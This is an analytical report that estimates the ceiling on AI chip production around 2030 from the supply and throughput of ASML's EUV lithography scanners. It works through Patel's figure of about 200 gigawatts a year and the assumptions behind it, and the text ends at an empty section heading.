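# How fast advanced chip production can grow: estimates from the supply of EUV lithography machines

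## How advanced chips are printed, and what a capacity ceiling means

Chipmakers print the finest patterns on advanced computer chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Every leading AI chip depends on it. A single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines, and its output changes slowly enough that analysts can estimate it some years ahead. Several analysts have used the number of EUV machines they expect to be in place by 2030 to estimate how much AI hardware the world could produce that year. Their estimates are ceilings, or upper bounds on production, and some forecasts of AI progress now rely on them.

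### From wafer to chip

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that measure 300 mm across in advanced factories (also called 12-inch wafers). The factory builds many copies of the same circuit side by side on a wafer, then cuts it into rectangles called dies. A die for an AI processor is large, so one wafer yields only dozens of usable ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 50 to 85 percent of the dies on advanced wafers pass testing, and large dies pass less often than small ones.

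The factory builds the circuit in layers, and ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes the cycle of steps for each layer. The factory deposits a film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes under light. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases then etch away the material that the resist no longer protects. The factory may also bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer. The whole process can take up to six months for a wafer.

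The pattern comes from a mask, a plate that carries the design of one layer at several times its final size. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the machine's optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer, and that because each image covers only a small field, the machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. According to *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, the mask and wafer in an EUV machine move in sync past a narrow slit of light until the whole field has received the pattern. This is why the machine is called a scanner. In capacity estimates, an exposure means one pattern printed across all the fields on a wafer, of which there are dozens.

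A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company with roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced capacity for logic (chips that compute, as opposed to memory), names its recent nodes N5, N3 and N2, or 5, 3 and 2 nm. These names are labels, not measurements. Nvidia's B200, for example, is made on a "4 nm" process that belongs to the N5 family. TSMC calls its nodes "advanced" from 7 nm down. These made up 77 percent of its wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, while 5 nm and 3 nm alone made up 63 percent. The difference matters here because TSMC's original 7 nm process didn't use EUV.

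### Why only some layers need EUV

The finest detail that a scanner can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, and for dense lines in a single exposure it cannot fall below 0.25. The best of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nm and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises their aperture to 1.35. Their theoretical limit is therefore about 36 nm. A standard EUV scanner has an aperture of only 0.33, but its wavelength is so much shorter that the limit drops to about 10 nm. (Newer "High-NA" scanners, with an aperture of 0.55, go finer still.)

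Chipmakers can use DUV to print patterns too dense for a single DUV exposure by splitting them across two or four exposures. This requires more masks and process steps, and each extra step adds a risk of ruining the wafer, so a single EUV exposure is usually the better choice for the most intricate layers.

Factories use EUV only for the layers that need it and print the others with DUV light of 193 or 248 nm, which the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering describes as standard practice. One reason is price. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that an EUV scanner sells for $300 million to $400 million. The scanners also lose most of their light. No lens transmits EUV, so the optics consist of mirrors, each of which reflects only about 70 percent of the light that reaches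 it, and six in a row pass on roughly an eighth. By Patel's count, a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 masks, of which about 20 are EUV. The capacity ceilings are calculated from those 20 alone, on the assumption that there are enough DUV scanners for the other 50.

Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and just five chipmakers (TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron) have been running them in volume production. In October 2026, ASML said that its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to add more (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026).

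### What goes into an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models. The accelerator a data centre buys is a package of several pieces of silicon, some of which need far more EUV lithography than others.

The logic dies do the computing. In 2024 and 2025, accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all used logic dies from the 5 nm or 3 nm process families, so each die passed through EUV scanners many times.

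High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic and consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Memory makers use EUV on only a few layers, and Semiconductor Engineering describes DUV as still dominant for the core of the memory. But an AI data centre needs so many memory wafers that even a few EUV exposures on each add up. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 170,000 DRAM wafers and about 61,000 logic wafers. In his estimate, 3 nm logic accounts for a little over half of all the EUV exposures behind that gigawatt, and memory for most of the rest. Memory's share may well grow, since ASML reported increased adoption of EUV by DRAM makers in 2025.

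Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory chips, usually with TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which mounts them on a shared base with fine wiring between them. This wiring is coarser than a transistor's features, and ASML's scanner for advanced packaging uses 365 nm light, so packaging uses no EUV exposures. Packaging has its own capacity, which the industry also quotes in wafers per month (65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to reports collected by Epoch AI). Those wafers should not be added to the ones that carry transistors.

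### Ceiling, forecast, capacity and output

A capacity ceiling is the most the world could produce if scanners were the only limit, and buildings, memory, packaging, electricity and money never ran short. If the estimate's inputs are right, actual production can be lower than the ceiling but not higher.

A ceiling is therefore different from a forecast, which requires judging what customers will order and what else will go wrong. Patel's figure of about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year around 2030 is easily mistaken for a forecast if it is quoted without his condition, "assuming it's all allocated to AI, which it's not". Phones and PCs also need EUV.

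A capacity ceiling depends on the number of scanners, how fast they work, and the design of the wafers, so it rises if ASML builds more machines than expected.

Installed capacity is the number of wafers existing factories could process with all their equipment, not only their scanners. TSMC put its own at more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025. Most of that has little to do with AI, since the figure covers every node the company runs, including old ones that use smaller wafers, which TSMC counts as 12-inch equivalents.

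Actual output is the number of wafers that left the factories. TSMC does not publish wafer counts by node, so Epoch AI estimates them by dividing the revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. Its central estimates for 2025 are about 1.3 million wafers at 3 nm and 2.2 million at 5 nm, together around a fifth of the headline capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates 3 nm shipments that year at roughly 1.2 million. The two 3 nm estimates are within a tenth of each other, which is reasonably close for outside estimates, but nobody outside the company knows even last year's output exactly. A ceiling for 2030 given to two significant figures may therefore suggest more precision than the data support.

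Output can fall short of the scanner ceiling for reasons unrelated to scanners. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American accelerator designers used 98 percent of the CoWoS packaging supply in the last quarter of 2024. Another dozen EUV scanners would have barely increased the number of finished accelerators that quarter.

### Yearly production and the stock in use

A ceiling on production limits how many chips the world can add in a year. The total number running can exceed that limit because chips from earlier years stay in use. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years.

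How much this matters depends on growth. Suppose that factories turn out 10 gigawatts of AI chips every year and that each chip lasts five years. The stock in use climbs to 50 gigawatts, five times annual production, and stays there. Now suppose instead that production doubles every year. The latest year's chips then outweigh everything that came before, and the stock is only about 1.9 times annual production. The industry has recently looked much more like the second case, which is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* can leave retirements out of its running total without much harm. (The same database counts chips once they are delivered. Getting them installed and switched on takes longer.)

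Scanners accumulate, as chips do. ASML says that about 95 percent of the lithography systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Chip production in a given year therefore depends on the installed base, meaning all the scanners in place, rather than on the number ASML ships that year. Chip production can rise even when scanner deliveries are flat, and when chip production is flat, the stock of chips still grows until retirements catch up. AI compute therefore need not level off just because ASML can add only a modest number of machines a year.

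### The units

Chipmakers measure a factory's size in wafer starts per month, the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. A factory with 50,000 wafer starts per month starts 600,000 wafers a year, though the last of them won't be finished until well into the following year.

Exposures measure the work that scanners do. If each of those 600,000 wafers needs 20 EUV exposures, the plant needs 12 million a year. A plant making an older chip with ten EUV layers could start twice as many wafers with the same scanners, so wafer count alone is a poor guide to how much EUV capacity a plant uses.

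Gigawatts measure AI hardware by the electricity it draws. The unit is popular because data-centre developers plan in it, but a figure in gigawatts depends on what equipment is included. A chip's rated power is only about half of what a data centre draws to run it, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity. The computing power behind a gigawatt also changes with every generation of chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, accounts for 1,453 watts of computing equipment, excluding cooling, so one gigawatt covers about 690,000 H100s. The newer GB200 draws 2,090 watts and on paper has the computing power of 2.53 H100s. One gigawatt therefore covers about 480,000 GB200s, with the computing power of 1.2 million H100s.

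That last figure is in H100-equivalents, which correct for differences between chips. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of AI development, instead uses total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The two methods give nearly the same ratio for most chips. A bigger weakness is that both rely on specified speeds, which a chip will not reach if it has to wait for data from memory.

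Counts of chips and counts of H100-equivalents often appear side by side, but they aren't comparable. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes a July New York Times article that gives Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres. Subtracting the first figure from the second would not give the growth between January and July.

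### From scanners to compute

To calculate a ceiling, an analyst multiplies the number of scanners in place by the exposures one scanner makes in a year, which gives the world's yearly supply of EUV exposures. Multiplying that supply by the share used for AI chips and their memory gives the exposures available for AI. Dividing by the EUV exposures each wafer needs gives the number of wafers, and multiplying by the compute each wafer yields gives the total in gigawatts or H100-equivalents. Memory complicates the division because each logic wafer requires several DRAM wafers, which use exposures without adding computing power. To account for this, an analyst can calculate the exposures needed for a complete gigawatt of hardware, including logic and memory, and divide the yearly supply by that number.

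## The calculation from scanners to gigawatts, worked through on one estimate

With the exposures behind a complete gigawatt as the divisor, the whole calculation fits on one line:

G = S × E × a ÷ X

- G is the ceiling, in gigawatts of AI compute that the world's factories could make in a year.
- S is the number of scanners in place.
- E is the number of exposures one scanner makes in a year: its throughput in wafers per hour, times its availability, times the 8,760 hours in a year.
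- a is the AI share, the fraction of all EUV exposures that goes to AI hardware. It lies between 0 and 1.
- X is the number of EUV exposures behind one gigawatt. To find it, an analyst multiplies the wafers of each type in a gigawatt by the EUV exposures each of them needs, then adds up the types.

Since the formula only multiplies and divides, a scanner count that is 10 percent too high gives a ceiling that is 10 percent too high. X and a have to cover the same chips. A gigawatt of AI hardware contains ordinary processors, network switches and server memory as well as accelerators, so if X includes those other components, a must too.

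Patel's March 2026 estimate includes a value for every symbol. He gave it in conversation using round figures, and it is simple enough to check line by line.

### Exposures per gigawatt

Patel bases X on Rubin, the Nvidia generation due to ship in late 2026. A gigawatt of Rubin requires 61,000 logic wafers, about 55,000 at N3 and 6,000 at N5.

The N3 wafers also hold chips other than the main AI processors. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a report from Patel's firm, lists the other N3 chips that go with Rubin: the Vera CPU that sits beside the accelerators, the switches that connect them, and signal processors for the optical links. The report's figures also imply about six Rubin processors per N3 wafer, which would make 55,000 wafers per gigawatt roughly right.

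The figure of 170,000 DRAM wafers is high for two reasons. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the version that Rubin uses. Each Vera CPU comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as its predecessor.

At 20 EUV exposures each, the N3 wafers need 1.1 million exposures. Patel says that the N5 and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million, but he doesn't say how many exposures he assumes for either. The DRAM number can be worked out from the total if N5 wafers take about 14 exposures each:

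| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | EUV exposures per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| N5 logic | 6,000 | 14 (assumed) | 84,000 |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 4.8 (implied) | 816,000 |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2,000,000 |

So Patel's total implies about five EUV exposures per DRAM wafer. The number of exposures assumed per N5 wafer barely affects this figure, because there are so few N5 wafers. Assuming 10 instead of 14 would give 4.9 exposures per DRAM wafer, and assuming 20 would give 4.6.

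Five EUV layers is a reasonable average for the newest DRAM, although the three big memory makers differ widely. According to *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026), SK hynix uses four in its 1b generation and was reported to be planning five in the next, 1c. The market research firm TrendForce reports that SK hynix and Samsung both plan to use more than five. A Korean report posted by Chen in *Samsung enlarges 1c DRAM die size, yields stuck at 60%* gives six or seven for Samsung's 1c, down from a planned eight or nine. Micron had put EUV on only one layer of its equivalent generation when Lee (2025) described it.

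These differences matter because DRAM accounts for about 40 percent of the exposures in Patel's total. If all the memory came from a process with one EUV exposure, X would fall to 1.35 million and the final ceiling would rise from about 200 gigawatts to about 305. With seven exposures, X would be 2.37 million and the ceiling about 175. Neither extreme is likely, since no single company could supply all the memory. But the figure of five exposures per DRAM wafer is less certain than the figure of 20 per N3 wafer, and it gets much less attention.

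### Scanners per gigawatt

For the speed of a scanner, Patel takes 75 wafers per hour and 90 percent availability:

E = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 exposures a year

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives about 3.4 scanners per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5. The rounding makes little difference. With 700 scanners, the unrounded ratio gives 207 gigawatts and Patel's gives 200.

Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math* gives a throughput of 230 wafers per hour for ASML's current model, three times Patel's figure. But Chen infers from the size of an SK hynix order that scanners in real use process well under 100 wafers per hour, and suspects that high exposure doses slow them down.

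The availability figure could be a little generous. A working scanner may still sit idle waiting for wafers, but Patel's calculation treats every available hour as time spent exposing them. If scanners exposed wafers only 80 percent of the time, a gigawatt would need 3.8 scanners and the ceiling would drop to about 184 gigawatts.

### Why the figure is a yearly rate

A gigawatt requires 2 million exposures, which 3.5 scanners can make in a year. The same scanners can make another 2 million the next year, so they provide enough capacity for a gigawatt every year for as long as they run. The requirement is therefore 3.5 scanner-years per gigawatt, which seven scanners could also supply in six months.

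The ratio applies to annual output, so 700 scanners could produce 200 gigawatts every year, or 1,000 over five years, rather than 200 in total. A delivery of 100 new scanners adds about 29 gigawatts to the ceiling of every later year.

Patel compares about $1.2 billion for three and a half scanners with roughly $50 billion for a gigawatt of data centre. This comparison also charges the scanners' full price to a single year's output. Spread over a working life of ten years, their cost falls to about $120 million per gigawatt, or a quarter of one percent of the data centre's cost. Data-centre builders could therefore afford a much higher price for scanners, but Patel argues that ASML and its suppliers could not respond quickly by making many more.

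### How 300 scanners become 700

Patel puts the installed base in early 2026 at 250 to 300 scanners. He expects ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 in 2030. He gives no figures for 2028 and 2029, but even steps from 80 to 100 would give about 87 and 93. The last column of the table is the number of scanners divided by 3.5.

| | Scanners added | In place at year end | Ceiling if all exposures go to AI (GW a year) |
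|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | | 250–300 | 71–86 |
| 2026 | 70 | 320–370 | 91–106 |
| 2027 | 80 | 400–450 | 114–129 |
| 2028 | 87 | 487–537 | 139–153 |
| 2029 | 93 | 580–630 | 166–180 |
| 2030 | 100 | 680–730 | 194–209 |

Patel's 700 falls in the middle of the final range. To reach that figure, he has to assume chipmakers retire no scanners before 2031. He also treats every machine as equally fast, although he says the early ones were slower.

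The figure of 200 gigawatts is better read as the annual rate that factories could reach around the end of the decade than as output during 2030. The table counts scanners at the end of each year, and a scanner delivered in December 2030 adds nothing to that year's chip output. One delivered in the spring may not add much either, because ASML takes each machine apart for shipping and then has to rebuild and test it at the customer's site, which Patel says takes many months. Output during 2030 would depend mostly on the scanners in place at the end of 2029, which support 166 to 180 gigawatts.

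According to the first row, the scanners in place at the start of 2026 could already support 71 to 86 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Patel expects the United States, which leads the buildout, to add only about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers explain part of the gap because they take a large share of the exposures. Patel also says that the shortage in 2026 and 2027 is of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chipmakers install their machines, and that scanners become the main constraint only in 2028 or 2029. For the years before that, the formula's upper bound is valid but not very informative.

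Reports of ASML's plans since March 2026 differ somewhat from Patel's numbers. *ASML & The AI Lithography Cascade* (Cuofano, 2026) gives ASML's April plan as 60 standard EUV scanners in 2026, ten fewer than Patel assumed, and 80 in 2027. ASML has raised its plans for later years. Its finance chief told JPMorgan analysts that the company was looking for ways to make more than 110 EUV scanners in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that in October ASML was looking for capacity beyond the 30 percent increase already planned for 2028, and that some customers were interested in placing orders for 2029 and even 2030.

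If ASML ships 60 scanners in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 110 in each of the next three years, the installed base at the end of 2030 would be 720 to 770 scanners, enough for 206 to 220 gigawatts a year. That is only about 6 percent more than in the table. Most of the scanners installed by the end of 2030 either exist already or will arrive before ASML can expand much, so even a large increase in shipments late in the decade would add little to the 2030 total.

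### What Patel leaves out

Patel says openly that he has simplified in two ways, and they pull in opposite directions.

He sets a to 1, which leaves no exposures for other products. Chiam and colleagues expect AI chips, including the processors and network chips that go with accelerators, to take just under 60 percent of N3 wafers in 2026. N3 is only part of EUV production, so this figure isn't a measurement of a. If a were 0.6 in 2030, the ceiling would be 120 gigawatts instead of 200.

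He also ignores improvements in the scanners. ASML keeps raising their throughput, partly with stronger light sources, and Patel mentions an increase from 500 to 1,000 watts. If the 430 scanners added between 2026 and 2030 were on average 50 percent faster than the 75 wafers per hour he assumes, they would process as many wafers as 645 scanners at his assumed speed. The ceiling would then be about 260 gigawatts if every exposure went to AI, and about 160 with an AI share of 0.6. The 50 percent is only an illustration, but Patel's 200 gigawatts combines an optimistic simplification with a pessimistic one that partly cancels it, so it clearly isn't a worst case or a best case.

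The calculation also assumes that the data centres of 2030 will be filled with Rubin chips, which will be an old design by then. The interview doesn't discuss this assumption. Later chips may need more or fewer wafers per gigawatt. If a new chip draws more power from the same area of silicon, each gigawatt needs fewer wafers, so the ceiling in gigawatts rises even if each wafer does no more computing than before.

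### Altman's gigawatt a week

In *Abundant Intelligence*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he wants to build a factory that produces a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, or about 52 gigawatts a year. Patel's interviewer asked whether the supply of scanners would allow this. The essay says only that it will take "years", and the 2030 date comes from the interview.

At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, 52 gigawatts a year would occupy 182 scanners full time. That is about two-thirds of the world's EUV scanners in early 2026, but 26 percent of the 700 that Patel expects by the end of 2030. He calls the 52-gigawatt target "completely compatible" with the supply, and points out that OpenAI would have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell GPUs (Nvidia's generation before Rubin) deployed in 2026.

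The two quarters are shares of different totals, though. One is a share of a single supplier's current chips, which leaves out Google's and Amazon's own accelerators. The other is a share of all EUV exposures in the world, including those for phones. With an AI share of 0.6, OpenAI would need 43 percent of all the AI hardware the scanners could support.

Patel also mentions Elon Musk's wish to put 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029, and guesses that Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI's 52. The scanners could meet any one of these demands, but together they come to 256 gigawatts a year, which is above the ceiling even if no scanners are used for phone chips.

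Money may limit OpenAI before the supply of lithography machines does. At Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt, Altman's target of 52 gigawatts a year would cost $2.6 trillion a year to build. OpenAI rents much of its compute, which spreads the cost. Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that the company now projects $750 billion of compute spending by 2030. Patel estimates that renting a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion a year, so that budget would pay for 15 gigawatts over five years. Renting the 52 gigawatts built in a single year would cost $520 billion annually. The target fits OpenAI's projected budget only if other companies pay for most of the hardware, or if OpenAI reaches it well after 2030.

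Altman has also suggested inside OpenAI a total of 250 gigawatts by 2033, according to The Information's *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?*. At a gigawatt a week that would take almost five years, so OpenAI would have to reach the full rate by early 2029 or exceed it later. More recently, and more cautiously, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in the company's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure", and that OpenAI would add capacity to match credible demand.

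## How many exposures one scanner makes in a year

Patel's figure of 591,000 exposures a year is based on a speed of 75 wafers per hour. ASML's own figures are two to three times as high. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of conference slides, lists the NXE:3600D, which reached customers in 2021, at 160 wafers per hour and its successor, the NXE:3800E, at 220 or more. Both sets of speeds can be right, because ASML's come from a standard test, while a scanner in a factory usually has to deliver more light to each wafer and spends many hours not exposing wafers.

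### What a scanner does with a wafer

An EUV scanner has two wafer stages, fast-moving tables that hold one wafer each. While the scanner exposes the wafer on one stage, it measures the wafer on the other, and then the two swap places. ASML gives the largest field as 26 by 33 mm and rates its scanners on a wafer with 96 fields. For each field, the stage speeds up, passes the slit of light at a constant speed, brakes and moves to the next field.

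How slowly the wafer must pass the slit depends on the dose, the light energy that each square centimetre has to receive, and on how much light the source supplies. Twice the dose means twice as long under the light. Accelerating, braking and swapping wafers take the same time whatever the dose. The time for one wafer therefore has two parts:

seconds per wafer = fixed time + (fields × field area × dose) ÷ power at the wafer

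ASML doesn't quote the power at the wafer, but two speeds at different doses are enough to work out both parts. For the NXE:3400C, a model from 2019, ASML specifies at least 170 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and at least 135 at 30 mJ/cm². That is 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. The extra 10 mJ/cm² costs 5.5 seconds, so:

seconds per wafer ≈ 10.2 + 0.55 × dose

At 30 mJ/cm², each wafer spends 16.5 seconds under the light and 10.2 seconds on everything else, for a total of 26.7 seconds, or 135 wafers per hour. At 50 mJ/cm², the time under the light rises to 27.5 seconds and the total to 37.7, so the scanner processes about 96 wafers per hour. The split is approximate because both of ASML's speeds are minimum specifications.

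The same numbers imply that less than 1 percent of the source's light reached the wafer. The 96 fields cover 824 square centimetres, slightly more than the wafer's area because the outer fields extend past its edge. Delivering one extra mJ/cm² to that area in 0.55 seconds takes about 1.5 watts. The sources of that period produced about 250 watts, and the mirrors and the mask absorbed the difference.

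### Why factories use more light than the test

Chipmakers rarely publish their doses, but these probably exceed 30 mJ/cm² on the finest layers. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* page rates its High-NA scanner at 50 mJ/cm².

The main reason is randomness. One EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains only a fourteenth as many photons. At 30 mJ/cm², about 20 photons fall on each square nanometre, and the resist absorbs only some of them. Because they land at random, neighbouring spots receive slightly different amounts of light, which leaves lines with rough edges and occasionally stops a tiny hole from opening. The relative variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so doubling the dose reduces it by about 30 percent. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant interviewed by Semiconductor Engineering, expects that limiting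 this variation in finer features will take more photons per square centimetre, because the resist molecules are already so large relative to the features that better chemistry is hard to find. Metal-oxide resists absorb EUV well, but the traditional versions can need higher doses. Lam Research says its dry-applied version needs less light.

The table uses the 3400C's formula for the two newer models, on the guess that the fixed part takes the same 38 percent of the time at 30 mJ/cm² on all three. The results don't depend heavily on this guess.

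| Wafers per hour | 30 mJ/cm² (ASML's rating) | 50 mJ/cm² | 70 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 96 | 74 |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 113 | 88 |
| NXE:3800E | 220 | 156 | 121 |

The oldest of these scanners would expose about 75 wafers per hour, Patel's figure, at a dose of 70 mJ/cm². A 3800E would need a dose of more than 120 mJ/cm² to run that slowly. Dose can therefore explain most of the gap for the older scanners but not for the new ones.

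ASML's test conditions are favourable in other ways too. Maas and colleagues specify a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the source, but this mirror gradually picks up tin in use. Many masks also carry a pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps particles off the pattern. EUV light passes through it on the way to the mask and again on the way back, so a pellicle that transmits 90 percent of the light on each pass lets through only 81 percent overall. This lengthens exposure time as much as raising the dose by almost a quarter.

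### What scanners have actually produced

Maas and colleagues also report how many wafers ASML's scanners exposed, counting a wafer again each time it returned for another layer. The cumulative total was 59 million at the end of 2021 and 111 million a year later, so the scanners made about 52 million exposures in 2022. ASML had shipped 127 scanners by the start of 2022 and 181 by the end. The average over the year was about 151, which gives 345,000 exposures per scanner.

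That figure is a little low for a working scanner, because customers were still installing some of the machines. Dividing by the original 127 gives 409,000, which is too high because the new scanners made some of the exposures. The true average is between the two. Even the higher figure is only 47 wafers per hour around the clock, compared with 67.5 in Patel's calculation after allowing for downtime.

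The best machines did far better, with 51 scanners exposing more than half a million wafers each in 2022, up from 15 the year before. One 3600D averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week, or 121 per hour including pauses. By the formula, it must have used a dose below about 46 mJ/cm² or exposed fewer than 96 fields per wafer. So 50 mJ/cm² can't be the dose for all production, and layers with coarser patterns probably need much less.

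Two rules of thumb can be converted to exposures per scanner per year. SemiAnalysis once estimated that ten EUV scanners could support only about 15,000 N3 wafers a month at the source power and uptime of the time. At 20 exposures per wafer, that is 300,000 exposures a month for all ten, or 360,000 a year for each scanner. At 25 exposures per wafer, it would be 450,000 a year. SemiAnalysis is Patel's own firm, so this is better read as an earlier view from the same analysts than as an independent estimate, though it fits the 2022 count well.

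The other rule, from ASML, is one scanner per EUV layer for every 45,000 or so wafer starts a month, according to AnandTech's *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019*. That works out at 540,000 exposures a year per scanner. The model ASML was selling then, the NXE:3400B, had a target of 125 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm², so ASML was telling customers to plan on about half that speed, averaged over all hours. Judging by 2022, even that was too high for the fleet as a whole.

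| Basis | Exposures per scanner per year | Per hour, around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| All scanners in 2022 (Maas and colleagues) | 345,000–409,000 | 39–47 |
| N3 rule, 20 exposures per wafer (SemiAnalysis) | 360,000 | 41 |
| ASML's planning rule (AnandTech) | 540,000 | 62 |
| Patel | 591,000 | 67.5 |
| NXE:3800E at its rated speed without a stop | 1,930,000 | 220 |

### Availability and utilisation

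Availability is the share of all hours in which the scanner can run. Utilisation is the share of those hours in which it exposes wafers.

ASML's published figures show that its scanners were available about 75 percent of the time, on average, over 13 weeks in 2019, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. Updates accounted for about ten percentage points of the lost time, and customers who put them off reached about 85 percent. In *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, TRUMPF, the German company that supplies the lasers, described uptime as rising steadily to 90 percent. Patel's 90 percent is therefore plausible for a mature machine, and even 100 percent uptime would raise his total by only a ninth.

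Utilisation is harder to find, but the 2022 count allows a rough estimate. ASML had shipped 85 scanners by the end of 2020, all from the 3400 series, which Maas and colleagues rate at 112 or 135 wafers per hour depending on the version. If all the scanners shipped later were 3600Ds, the average rating in 2022 was about 140 wafers per hour. At a dose of 50 mJ/cm², this drops to 99 wafers per hour, so with 85 percent availability each scanner should have made about 740,000 exposures that year. The actual number was about half that. If the typical dose was 70 mJ/cm², the expected number falls to 570,000, and the actual number was 60 to 72 percent of that.

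So between 30 and 50 percent of the possible exposures were lost for reasons other than dose and breakdowns. These include waiting for wafers, swapping masks between products, and setting scanners aside to develop the next process. Demand also affects the number of exposures. In the first quarter of 2023 the scanners exposed 13 million wafers, an annual rate of only 280,000 each. They can't have become a fifth slower in a few months, so more of them must have been idle or still waiting for installation.

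Some exposures produced no chips. If a pattern lands out of line with the layer below, the factory strips the resist and prints it again. It also runs test wafers to check the scanner's focus and alignment. ASML's count presumably includes both, since it covers all wafers exposed, not just those sold. The number of useful exposures in 2022 was therefore even lower, though there is no public figure for how much lower.

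A chip shortage should raise utilisation, because chipmakers that can sell every wafer have good reason to keep their scanners supplied and to delay non-urgent maintenance. The 2022 average is therefore a conservative estimate for the years around 2030, at least if demand for AI chips stays as strong as it was in 2026.

### The 1,000-watt source

In February 2026, ASML revealed that it had run an EUV source at 1,000 watts, compared with about 600 in current machines. The demonstration took place in April 2025, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The source makes EUV light by firing laser pulses at droplets of molten tin, which turns each droplet into plasma. The largest single contribution to the extra power came from doing this 100,000 times a second, up from 60,000 in commercial sources.

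Teun van Gogh, who runs ASML's line of standard EUV scanners, told Reuters that customers should be able to process about 330 wafers per hour by the end of the decade, up from 220 (CGTN, 2026). By April 2026, ASML had become slightly more cautious about the date, giving 2031 in its *Transcript video Q1 2026* (2026) and "the start of the next decade" in its *Transcript investor call Q1 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts a 300-wafer model, the NXE:4200G, in 2030 or 2031 and the 330-wafer NXE:4200H in 2032 or 2033. On that schedule, no 330-wafer scanners will be producing chips in 2030.

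More light alone would not raise the speed to 330 wafers per hour. On the split used above, a 3800E at 30 mJ/cm² takes about 16.4 seconds per wafer, of which 10.1 are exposure and 6.3 are fixed. Raising the power from 600 to 1,000 watts cuts the exposure time to 6.1 seconds and raises the speed to about 290 wafers per hour. To reach 330, ASML also has to cut the fixed time to less than five seconds, with faster stages and wafer handling.

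The stronger source would help chipmakers more at the higher doses used in production, because the wafer spends more of its time under the light. At 70 mJ/cm², the source on its own would speed up the 3800E by 46 percent, compared with 33 percent at 30 mJ/cm². Faster stages would help less than the rating suggests.

ASML expects "some time" to pass before it can sell a 1,000-watt source. Pellicles, among other things, have to improve first. Current ones, made of a silicon-based composite, transmit a little over 90 percent of the light at 380 watts. Tom's Hardware describes carbon nanotube pellicles as the candidates for 600 to 1,000 watts. These transmit up to 97 percent, so up to 94 percent of the light would remain after two passes, instead of about 81 percent. In *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, van Gerven (2026) reports a projected 400 to 500 wafers per hour in the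 longer run and concludes that source power won't limit throughput.

### Which scanners can be upgraded

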